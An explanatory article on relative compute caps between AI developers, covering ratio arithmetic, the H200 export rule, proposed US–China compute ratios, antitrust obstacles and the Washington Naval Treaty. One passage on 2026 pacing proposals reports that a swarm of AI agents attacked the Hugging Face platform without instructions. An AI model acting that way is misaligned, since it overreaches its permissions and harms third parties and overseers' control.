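# Relative compute caps between AI developers and the shift of effort into uncapped inputs

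## What a relative compute cap limits, and what it leaves free

A relative compute cap limits one AI developer's computing power, or compute, to a fixed multiple of a rival's. Suppose developer A has a mix of chips with the combined power of 1,000,000 Nvidia H100s, a processor that data centres use to build and run AI models, and developer B has the equivalent of 500,000. If A may hold at most twice B's compute, it is already at its limit and can add at most two H100 equivalents for each one B adds. The cap does not restrict how well A uses its chips, what data it trains on or whom it hires.

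A relative compute cap limits only the ratio of developer A's compute to developer B's, so A's permitted total rises and falls with B's holdings. An absolute cap would hold A to a fixed quantity, such as 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of how much compute B had.

No public record shows two AI developers agreeing to such a ratio. The nearest precedents are the ratio rules in chip export policy and in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. A and B are companies in this example, though the arithmetic is the same for two countries.

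### The inputs to an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material a model learns from, such as text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the methods that turn data into a working model, including the network's design and training procedure. Compute is the hardware that runs these methods. People supply the expertise behind all three, and sometimes they make large gains without more data or compute. For example, the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind large language models, worked with about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

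A developer uses compute for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference runs a finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the developer's own engineers. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and then trains on the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts those attempts as inference.

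H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are single arithmetic steps, and their number measures how much computing a training run took. Suppose each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. A's stock then performs roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and B's performs half that. If A's engineers raise the rate to 50% of peak, A gets a quarter more work from the same chips, but its number of H100-equivalents doesn't change.

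### One factor of a product

A simple formula relates the hardware to what a developer gets out of it:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It includes gains from better data, to the extent that a model learns more per operation from a cleaner or better-chosen dataset. In the example below, both developers have an efficiency of 1 on the day the cap begins, and one or both then improve.

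| Case | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 to 1 |
| A doubles its efficiency | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 4 to 1 |
| B doubles its efficiency | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Both double their efficiency | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 to 1 |

In every row A holds exactly twice B's chips and complies with the cap. Written out, A's lead in effective compute is

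(A's efficiency ÷ B's efficiency) × (A's compute ÷ B's compute)

and the rule holds only the second bracket to 2. The cap binds one factor of a product. Progress that both developers share cancels out of the first bracket. An improvement that one has and the other lacks does not, so a developer under a ratio cap has a reason to keep its methods secret as well as to find new ones.

Efficiency gains weaken absolute limits even when every developer makes the same gains, because reaching a given capability then takes fewer operations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed for this reason that regulators eventually move from compute thresholds to capability thresholds.

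If A cannot buy more chips, it can put the money and staff into better methods. Moving effort from a capped input to an uncapped one is called substitution, and the case against a compute cap depends largely on how much substitution is possible. The formula probably overstates A's freedom because it treats efficiency as independent of compute. Researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips, and Larsen and Dean list experiment compute among the inputs to AI development, alongside training compute and labour. A cap on A's chips would therefore slow A's search for better algorithms to some degree. Performance also rises predictably with compute but not in proportion to it, so doubling effective compute does not make a model twice as good.

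A cap on holdings also leaves a developer free to choose how it divides its chips. Larsen and Dean give an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research and development that makes models more capable, and 19% for serving customers. On those shares, A would have 640,000 H100-equivalents for research and B would have 320,000. If A stopped serving customers and moved that compute to research, it would have 830,000, about 2.6 times B's figure, without acquiring any chips. The lost revenue makes such a complete shift unlikely, but outsiders would struggle to notice a smaller one.

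### Why limits fall on compute

When governments and researchers want to limit an input to AI, they usually choose compute. The standard argument for this choice comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang with highlighting compute's importance in 2018. They argue that large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Compute is also excludable, because a government or supplier can keep physical chips from a buyer, and quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and know how fast each type runs. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

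Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control than compute, because people can easily copy them and one person's use doesn't limit another's. Controlling compute would let policymakers see who is building what, steer resources towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss several tools, including a compute cap that works through physical limits on the links between chips.

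They focus on deep learning, which needs more compute than some other AI techniques, and they admit that this biases them towards finding compute important. They list algorithmic progress, hardware progress, and dangerous narrow models that need little compute among the reasons compute governance might fail. Their claim that compute is easy to measure applies better to chips than to how they are used. Larsen and Dean want auditors to separate capability research from a company's other work, but they acknowledge that the difference is hard to define precisely.

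Under a ratio cap, inspectors could count developer A's chips with some confidence, but A would then turn to the inputs that are hardest to detect, withhold and count.

### Why rivals might prefer a ratio

A and B have little reason to care about a particular number of chips, but each fears falling behind. If A alone scrapped half its chips, it would have 500,000, the same as B. If both scrapped half, A would keep its two-to-one lead and both would pay for fewer machines. In the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies described the same problem, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

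ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comparing a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. The comparison only partly suits a compute ratio. A country with enough missiles to retaliate can tolerate a rival with more, but a developer with half its rival's compute has no comparable protection and might see a two-to-one rule as keeping it permanently in second place.

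B would still gain something, because the rule stops A from pulling further ahead in chips and makes A slow its buying if B does. A gains less, since the rule doesn't stop B from catching up, and A would probably want a limit on B in return. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordinated slowing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States' lead. A leading developer that thinks this way would presumably want a ratio that keeps it ahead.

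A relative cap does not slow anyone by itself. Developers A and B could grow to 10,000,000 and 5,000,000 H100-equivalents and still comply. A slower pace requires a second rule, unless B has its own reasons to stop growing.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The July letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately moderating the speed of progress across all the leading developers. The letter set no limit on compute or anything else, and the signatories did not agree on what the tools should be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would start designing them before the government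 stepped in.

Amodei followed in September with a plan. He gave two reasons for urgency: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
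2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

A compute cap could serve the second step, but Amodei's outline puts the limit on the "rate of unchecked AI progress", not on chips.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. None of the accord's four layers of oversight limits compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists them as technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

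Proposals since October have been more specific, and most restrict something other than compute. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that month under which a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave no starting value. Because perplexity measures the model itself, such a limit would cover some gains from algorithms and data that a compute cap would miss.

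Eight days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, none of which would cap compute. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

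A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department sets safety rules, Cappelletti (2026) reported in September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, puts the trigger for the pause at 10²⁵ training operations, which is an absolute limit. At the speed assumed above, A's whole stock would pass it in about seven hours and B's in fourteen, so the pause would apply to both. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

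The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has proposed rules on how companies divide their compute. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, suggests allocation floors, or minimum shares, such as 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. In November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should first publish audited reports of how they use their chips. Larsen and Dean then proposed combining such reports with a cap, for instance 15%, on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase of AI-driven progress, by a year.

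A relative compute cap limits the compute a company can spend on improving its models to a share of its own total, regardless of how much its rivals have. Under a 15% cap, company A with 1 million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 for this research, and company B with 500,000 could use 75,000. If A tripled its chips while B added none, A could use 450,000, and its lead in research compute would grow from two to one to six to one.

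Amodei also wants to limit Chinese compute by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his reasoning that tighter export controls would help the United States keep its lead, which would give its companies room to develop models more carefully. He is concerned here with relative position, but the measure restricts only one side and does not set the limit as a multiple of the other side's compute.

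## How a ratio rule works, and the ratio rules tried or proposed

For two parties, a relative compute cap comes down to one line:

C_A ≤ r × C_B

C_A is A's compute, C_B is B's, and r is the permitted ratio, which was 2 in the earlier example. If A and B, whether companies or countries, both triple their compute every year, then after two years A has gone from 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to 9,000,000, and B from 500,000 to 4,500,000. The ratio is still 2, but the combined total has grown ninefold and A's lead has grown from 500,000 to 4,500,000.

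The cap slows A only if B grows more slowly than A would like to. If B doubles its compute each year while A has the money to triple its own, the rule limits A to 4,000,000 after two years instead of 9,000,000.

### Supplying a rival, and holding one back

Once A is at its limit, each H100-equivalent that B adds lets A add r more, so A has a reason to sell B chips or lend it the money to buy them. Suppose r is 2 and A has bought ahead, holding 1,300,000 H100-equivalents against B's 500,000, which puts it 300,000 over its limit. A could scrap the excess, or it could sell 100,000 to B, which would leave them with 1,200,000 and 600,000. In general, A can eliminate an excess of E by transferring E ÷ (1 + r) to B. The sale would keep all the chips in use, so it would disappoint anyone who wants the cap to reduce total compute, though it might satisfy someone who mainly fears one developer pulling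 away from the rest.

B can also use the link against A by threatening to delay its own purchases. If B puts off an order for 100,000 chips, A loses room for 200,000. The delay also leaves B with less compute, so the threat is most believable when B is short of money or electricity and would have bought little anyway.

B would give up less by hiding chips. If it reports only 400,000 of its 500,000 under a 2-to-1 cap, A's ceiling drops from 1,000,000 to 800,000 and the true ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Under an absolute cap, a party that hides chips gains only the use of those chips, while under a ratio cap it also lowers its rival's ceiling.

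The agreement has to specify what happens when B's compute shrinks. If B goes bankrupt and sells 100,000 chips abroad, A might have to switch off 200,000. The parties could avoid this by only barring A from buying more chips while it is over the limit, but A would then have a larger lead until B recovered.

A may win a limit on B in return, written C_B ≤ s × C_A. The two limits are compatible only if r × s is at least 1, because C_A ≤ r × C_B ≤ r × s × C_A. With r = 2 and s = 1, B may catch up with A but not overtake it. With r = 2 and s = ½, the ratio is locked at two to one. Neither party can add a chip first without breaking its own limit, so they have to grow in step, and either can stop the other's growth by not growing itself. A locked ratio is the only kind of ratio rule that could slow both parties, provided at least one of them wanted to slow down.

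### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, "twice a rival's compute" is ambiguous. Suppose company A has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, B has 500,000 and C has 100,000, and the rule caps A at twice some reference figure. The last column shows A's cap after a small company, D, joins with 20,000.

| Reference for A's limit | A's ceiling | After D joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rival (B) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
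| Average of the rivals | 600,000 | about 413,000 |
| Total of the rivals | 1,200,000 | 1,240,000 |

Under an average, A has a reason to keep small companies out of the agreement, and its rivals have a reason to bring them in. If B bought C, A's ceiling under either of the first two references would rise to 1,200,000, even though no company had added chips. The rivals' combined total does not change when they merge or split, which makes it harder to manipulate. A limit of twice everyone else's total is the same as a limit of two-thirds of all the compute in the agreement.

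The nearest-rival version would also have an odd effect if it applied to every company, because the smallest company's total would determine the limit for all the others. B could hold only twice C's 100,000, so it would have to give up 300,000. A's ceiling would then fall to twice B's new total, or 400,000.

### Stocks and yearly additions

A ratio can apply to the total compute each party holds or to the compute it adds each year. Suppose A holds 10 units and B holds 1, and a rule lets B add half as much as A each year. If A adds 10 units a year, B can add 5.

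| | A's stock | B's stock | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| After 1 year | 20 | 6 | 3.3 to 1 |
| After 2 years | 30 | 11 | 2.7 to 1 |
| After 5 years | 60 | 26 | 2.3 to 1 |

The two-to-one limit on additions removes most of A's lead in the first year, because the new chips soon outnumber the old. After that, the ratio of stocks slowly approaches 2. To keep its ten-to-one lead, A would have to hold B to 1 unit in the first year instead of 5.

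Additions are easier to count than a stock, because a seller has invoices for what it ships, while a stock includes chips bought years ago from many suppliers. A rule on additions also ignores chips that wear out. Easier counting probably helps explain why the only ratio rule for AI chips now in force uses shipments.

### The H200 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved customers in China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, set out the details in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip is no faster than a set limit and the exporter meets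 a list of conditions.

One of the conditions is a ratio. For each product, the exporter has to show that

processing power shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × processing power shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The rule measures this power as total processing performance, a score for a chip's arithmetic speed. If the chips are identical, it makes no difference whether inspectors add up scores or count units. Both sides of the formula cover the period from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application, so the limit is cumulative rather than yearly.

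This rule caps the party that is behind. China takes A's place in the formula, the United States supplies the reference, and r is 0.5. This changes the incentives, because Nvidia gains permission to sell one H200 in China for every two it sells in the United States. American customers had been buying the H200 well before the rule began, so exporters started with a large allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate it at as many as 2 million chips, which implies about 4 million sold in the United States. The allowance then grows only when American customers buy more H200s. Purchases of newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, do not raise it, although BIS could open a new allowance by approving another product on the same terms.

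The rule therefore limits one stream of chips but doesn't fix the ratio of computing power between the two countries. It doesn't count processors that Huawei makes in China or Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own. Suppose the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. Shipping China another 2 million H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, would cut the American lead from tenfold to fivefold, and every shipment could comply with the 50% limit.

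Under the other conditions, exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. BIS intends to check relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, but the ratio depends on sales data that the exporter supplies.

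In practice, the ratio has probably not limited sales. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, but Nvidia has not explained why. The licensing policy remains in place, but little or no trade is taking place under it.

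### Ten to one, or eight or nine to one

Before BIS wrote the H200 rule, John Moolenaar proposed a cap on China's total compute in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chaired. He asked for two limits. American companies would be allowed to sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities. China's aggregate computing power, counting both the chips it makes and the chips it buys, would be limited to 10% of America's.

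Moolenaar argued for the second limit because a rule about individual chips doesn't limit how many a country can accumulate. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He also wanted the gap between the two countries to keep widening, but under a fixed ratio it widens only in absolute terms, as both countries' totals grow. If the United States grows from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents and China from 1 million to 10 million, the gap grows from 9 million to 90 million while the ratio stays at 10 to 1.

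Under the 10% limit, exports fill whatever room China's own production leaves:

permitted exports = 10% of US compute − China's compute from all other sources

If the United States has 20 units of compute and China has 1, a 10-to-1 rule limits China to 2. If Chinese factories add 0.6 in the year, American companies may sell China 0.4. If the factories add 1.2, China has 2.2, permitted exports fall to zero, and the ratio drops to about 9 to 1, which export licensing cannot restore. Each chip Huawei makes reduces the number Nvidia may sell to China by one, and every ten chips that American data centres install raise it by one.

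The letter treats cloud services separately. Chinese customers could rent chips in American-owned data centres if the chips met the same quality limit. The provider would log their computing jobs and keep out military users and large training runs. Moolenaar counts chips made in China and chips sold to it toward the 10% limit, so rented compute apparently would not count.

Phillips-Robins and Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, accept the administration's decision to sell chips and ask how to limit the damage. They see the H200 rule's use of a ratio as a good sign but consider the level too generous. They estimate the current American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest aiming for about 8 or 9 to 1, with tighter rules later if the government approves more powerful chips. Like Moolenaar, they would tie the quality of exported chips to that of Chinese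 chips. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, the Huawei 910C.

The proposals are less similar than their numbers make them look. In the table, the United States starts with 10 units and adds 10 during the year, while China starts with 1.

| Rule | China's stock after a year | Most that China can add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 on stocks (Moolenaar) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
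| 9 to 1 on stocks (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 to 1 on stocks (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 to 1 on all additions | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The last row shows what the H200 rule's ratio would allow if it covered every chip, which it does not. Moving from 10:1 to 8:1 lets China add 50% more in the first year than staying at 10:1 would, but the total added is still less than a third of what a 2:1 rule on additions would allow.

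Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate Chinese capacity every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies are not set up for commercial research and that a yearly figure magnifies mistakes. If the estimate is too low, the government approves a year's worth of exports that it should have refused, and the chips keep working for years. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the United States tightened its controls in 2023. Since nobody knows China's stock precisely, Phillips-Robins and Tan advise officials to decide which error they fear more and set the ratio accordingly, with a stricter ratio if they worry most about Chinese progress.

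Relative limits are partly a return to older policy. Before 2022, Phillips-Robins and Tan write, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then dropped that relative goal and sought the largest lead it could get. The Trump administration has gone back to relative limits, mostly by comparing the age and speed of chips. Moolenaar, like Phillips-Robins and Tan, wants the comparison to cover quantity as well, because a developer with enough older chips can still train competitive models.

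Neither national ratio is law. The rule that BIS adopted five months after Moolenaar's letter contains no limit on China's total compute.

### The shares in the AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's last attempt at the problem, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used percentages. BIS published it in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the framework widened controls on advanced chips and model weights. The framework also let trusted data-centre companies build abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. An American company with the broadest form of this approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that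 group.

For a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, those shares meant at least 500,000 at home and up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 of those in any one country. The limits were based on the company's own total, so they would rise with its purchases even if no rival bought anything. A country could also host several companies, each with its own 7%. The shares belong with ratio rules because they scale with growth, but they governed only where a company put its chips and would not stop one developer from outbuilding another.

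No company ever had to comply with them under threat of enforcement. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The text remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted that Commerce had not yet taken the formal steps to rescind it. BIS rescinded it in a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also removed the data-centre authorisation that contained the shares. The framework therefore shows how officials can write a limit as a share, but not how companies respond to one.

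### A limit imposed by one side

These are all American rules or proposed rules about what American companies may sell and where they may build. China has not agreed to any of them, which limits what we can learn from them about a cap between willing parties.

The United States can refuse a licence but cannot stop Chinese factories from making chips, so its ratio holds only while Chinese production, smuggled chips and rented compute stay below the limit. China has no duty to report its chips, and staying under the limit gives it no assurance about American behaviour. It can also turn down the allowance, as Beijing did with most of the H200s. The United States can change the ratio whenever its policy changes. It replaced a presumption of refusal with a 50% allowance in a single regulation, without prior notice or public comment.

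In an agreement, A would accept a ceiling in exchange for something, such as a limit on B or access to B's records. B would have reason to care about A's compliance, and A would have something to lose by cheating. The naval treaties are closer to that arrangement than the export rules are. The export rules are still useful as examples of how limits are drafted and calculated, and of how a party behaves under a limit it never agreed to.

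Renting is one such response. BIS's November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight report the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, or roughly 570 chips at the top speed that the H200 rule permits. The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents these measures as bringing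 remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. A cap between two companies would need a similar provision, because otherwise A could stay under its ceiling by renting from a cloud provider outside the agreement.

### Antitrust law and a cap between companies

Two American companies that make an agreement about compute have to consider competition law, unlike governments making a treaty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, though the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight identifies this prohibition as the central legal problem for pacing agreements.

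Whether the agreement is legal depends largely on how a court classifies it. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think that an agreement to slow development could count as a restriction of output, and that a safety justification would be unlikely to save it if a court treated it as illegal per se. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

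A compute cap restricts an input rather than a product, since companies sell access to models and not the chips that run them. That distinction might not help them much in court, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers or train fewer models, and a plaintiff would say that this was the purpose of the agreement.

A ratio rule can reveal a competitor's compute holdings, which an absolute cap does not. With a fixed limit of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, each company can check its own total against a published number. Under a ratio, A has to know its ceiling, and anyone who knows the ceiling and r can work out B's holdings. If an auditor tells A that it may have 1,200,000 at a ratio of 2, A learns that B has 600,000. Competitors normally keep such figures private, and antitrust authorities worry when they exchange them. Using the total of several rivals as the reference would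 reduce the problem, because A would learn only their sum.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about slowing down. He argues that they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects it. Under that doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project.

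Lawrence's argument would suit a narrow agreement better than a broad one. If two companies jointly tested a dangerous model and agreed not to train its successor until the tests were finished, they could tie the restriction to the joint testing. It is harder to think of a joint project that would need A to hold no more than twice B's chips indefinitely.

According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public statements about pacing already amount to an illegal agreement.

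Existing antitrust protections fit a compute cap poorly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, spares them the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight consider it only partial protection for pacing. Two companies that only promise to hold fewer chips are not doing research together, so to qualify they would need a real joint programme and a convincing reason for including the cap in it.

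Companies can also use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which the department says whether it currently expects to challenge a plan they describe. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses this route along with a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies reassured companies that they could exchange technical warnings, but the statement did not address output or strategic plans and may not cover the pace of development. Even if the department issued a favourable letter, private plaintiffs could still sue.

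A statutory exemption would give more certainty. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. Enforcers have shown little enthusiasm. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also saw no need for an exemption. The matter was still unsettled in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release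 of new capabilities needed special protection.

Ferguson's objection is strongest against the locked ratio, in which two companies would agree on who stays first and who stays second. A one-sided cap on the leader is easier to defend because B is still free to catch up and newcomers have no cap.

The companies could avoid making an agreement with each other if Congress or a regulator set the cap, because competitors don't conspire by obeying the same law. Amodei seems to have seen the difficulty, since he acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

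An American waiver would not cover Europe, where the same companies sell their models. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required on emissions, after they had worked together on technology to reduce them. A compute cap between companies would contain a similar promise to hold back.

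## The naval treaties: a ratio cap and the ships it left out

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which held their capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) to fixed proportions. It is the best-documented agreement of this kind between rivals. Competition law was no obstacle because the parties were governments.

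Three of the five powers were close to a naval arms race that they could hardly afford or did not want to pay for. The United States was building a battle fleet to match Britain's, Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain had reluctantly decided to compete (Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994). The navy was the largest part of Japan's budget and the largest single expense in America's (Fanning, *Peace and Disarmament*, 1994).

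Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships totaling 846,000 tons, 15 of them unfinished. In return he asked Britain to give up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. The United States finally gave up 771,000 tons, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

### What the treaty limited

The treaty sets one ceiling for each country's capital ships and another for its aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

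| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Many accounts give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, but the figure for France and Italy calculated from the tonnages is 1.67. A Kansas State University lecture gives it as 1.66.

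The treaty states no ratio. The negotiators agreed on proportions but wrote them down as fixed tonnages, so each country's cap was absolute. Japan therefore could not lower the American ceiling by hiding or postponing a ship, as it could have under a true ratio cap. The fleets took time to reach the agreed proportions. The British Empire started with 22 capital ships totaling 580,450 tons and the United States with 18 totaling 500,650, and the two would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones.

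A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, the signatories could not start building one for ten years, and after that they could build one only to replace a ship that was at least 20 years old.

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with the load. The negotiators fixed the load by defining "standard" displacement as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, food and fresh water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The American cruiser *Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons by this measure and 11,512 tons fully loaded.

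Countries could also rebuild their old capital ships to protect them against aircraft and submarines, adding up to 3,000 tons to each. The United States and Japan used this to make their battleships much more capable. Britain did not, and Goldstein and Maurer record British complaints that the Americans had gone beyond what the treaty allowed. Modernisation gave a navy more fighting power from about the same counted tonnage, roughly as better algorithms give a developer more capability from the same compute under a cap.

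The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a country could build, but none of these ships could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. France had refused restrictions on smaller warships, which it hoped would keep it ahead of Italy and give it leverage over Britain. Britain would accept rough equality with the United States in capital ships but wanted a larger cruiser force.

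### From battleships to cruisers

Cruisers were smaller than battleships, and navies used them to scout for the battle fleet and protect trade routes. *Treaty Cruiser*, a short history of the type, dates the start of the heavy cruiser race to 1922, when Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By 1924 Japan had begun, ordered or authorised 11 cruisers, 24 destroyers and 22 submarines since the conference, according to a newspaper count in *Naval Power* (Papers Past). These vessels totalled 145,406 tons, nearly half Japan's total allowance for capital ships. Over the same period Britain had begun one minelaying cruiser and the United States three submarines.

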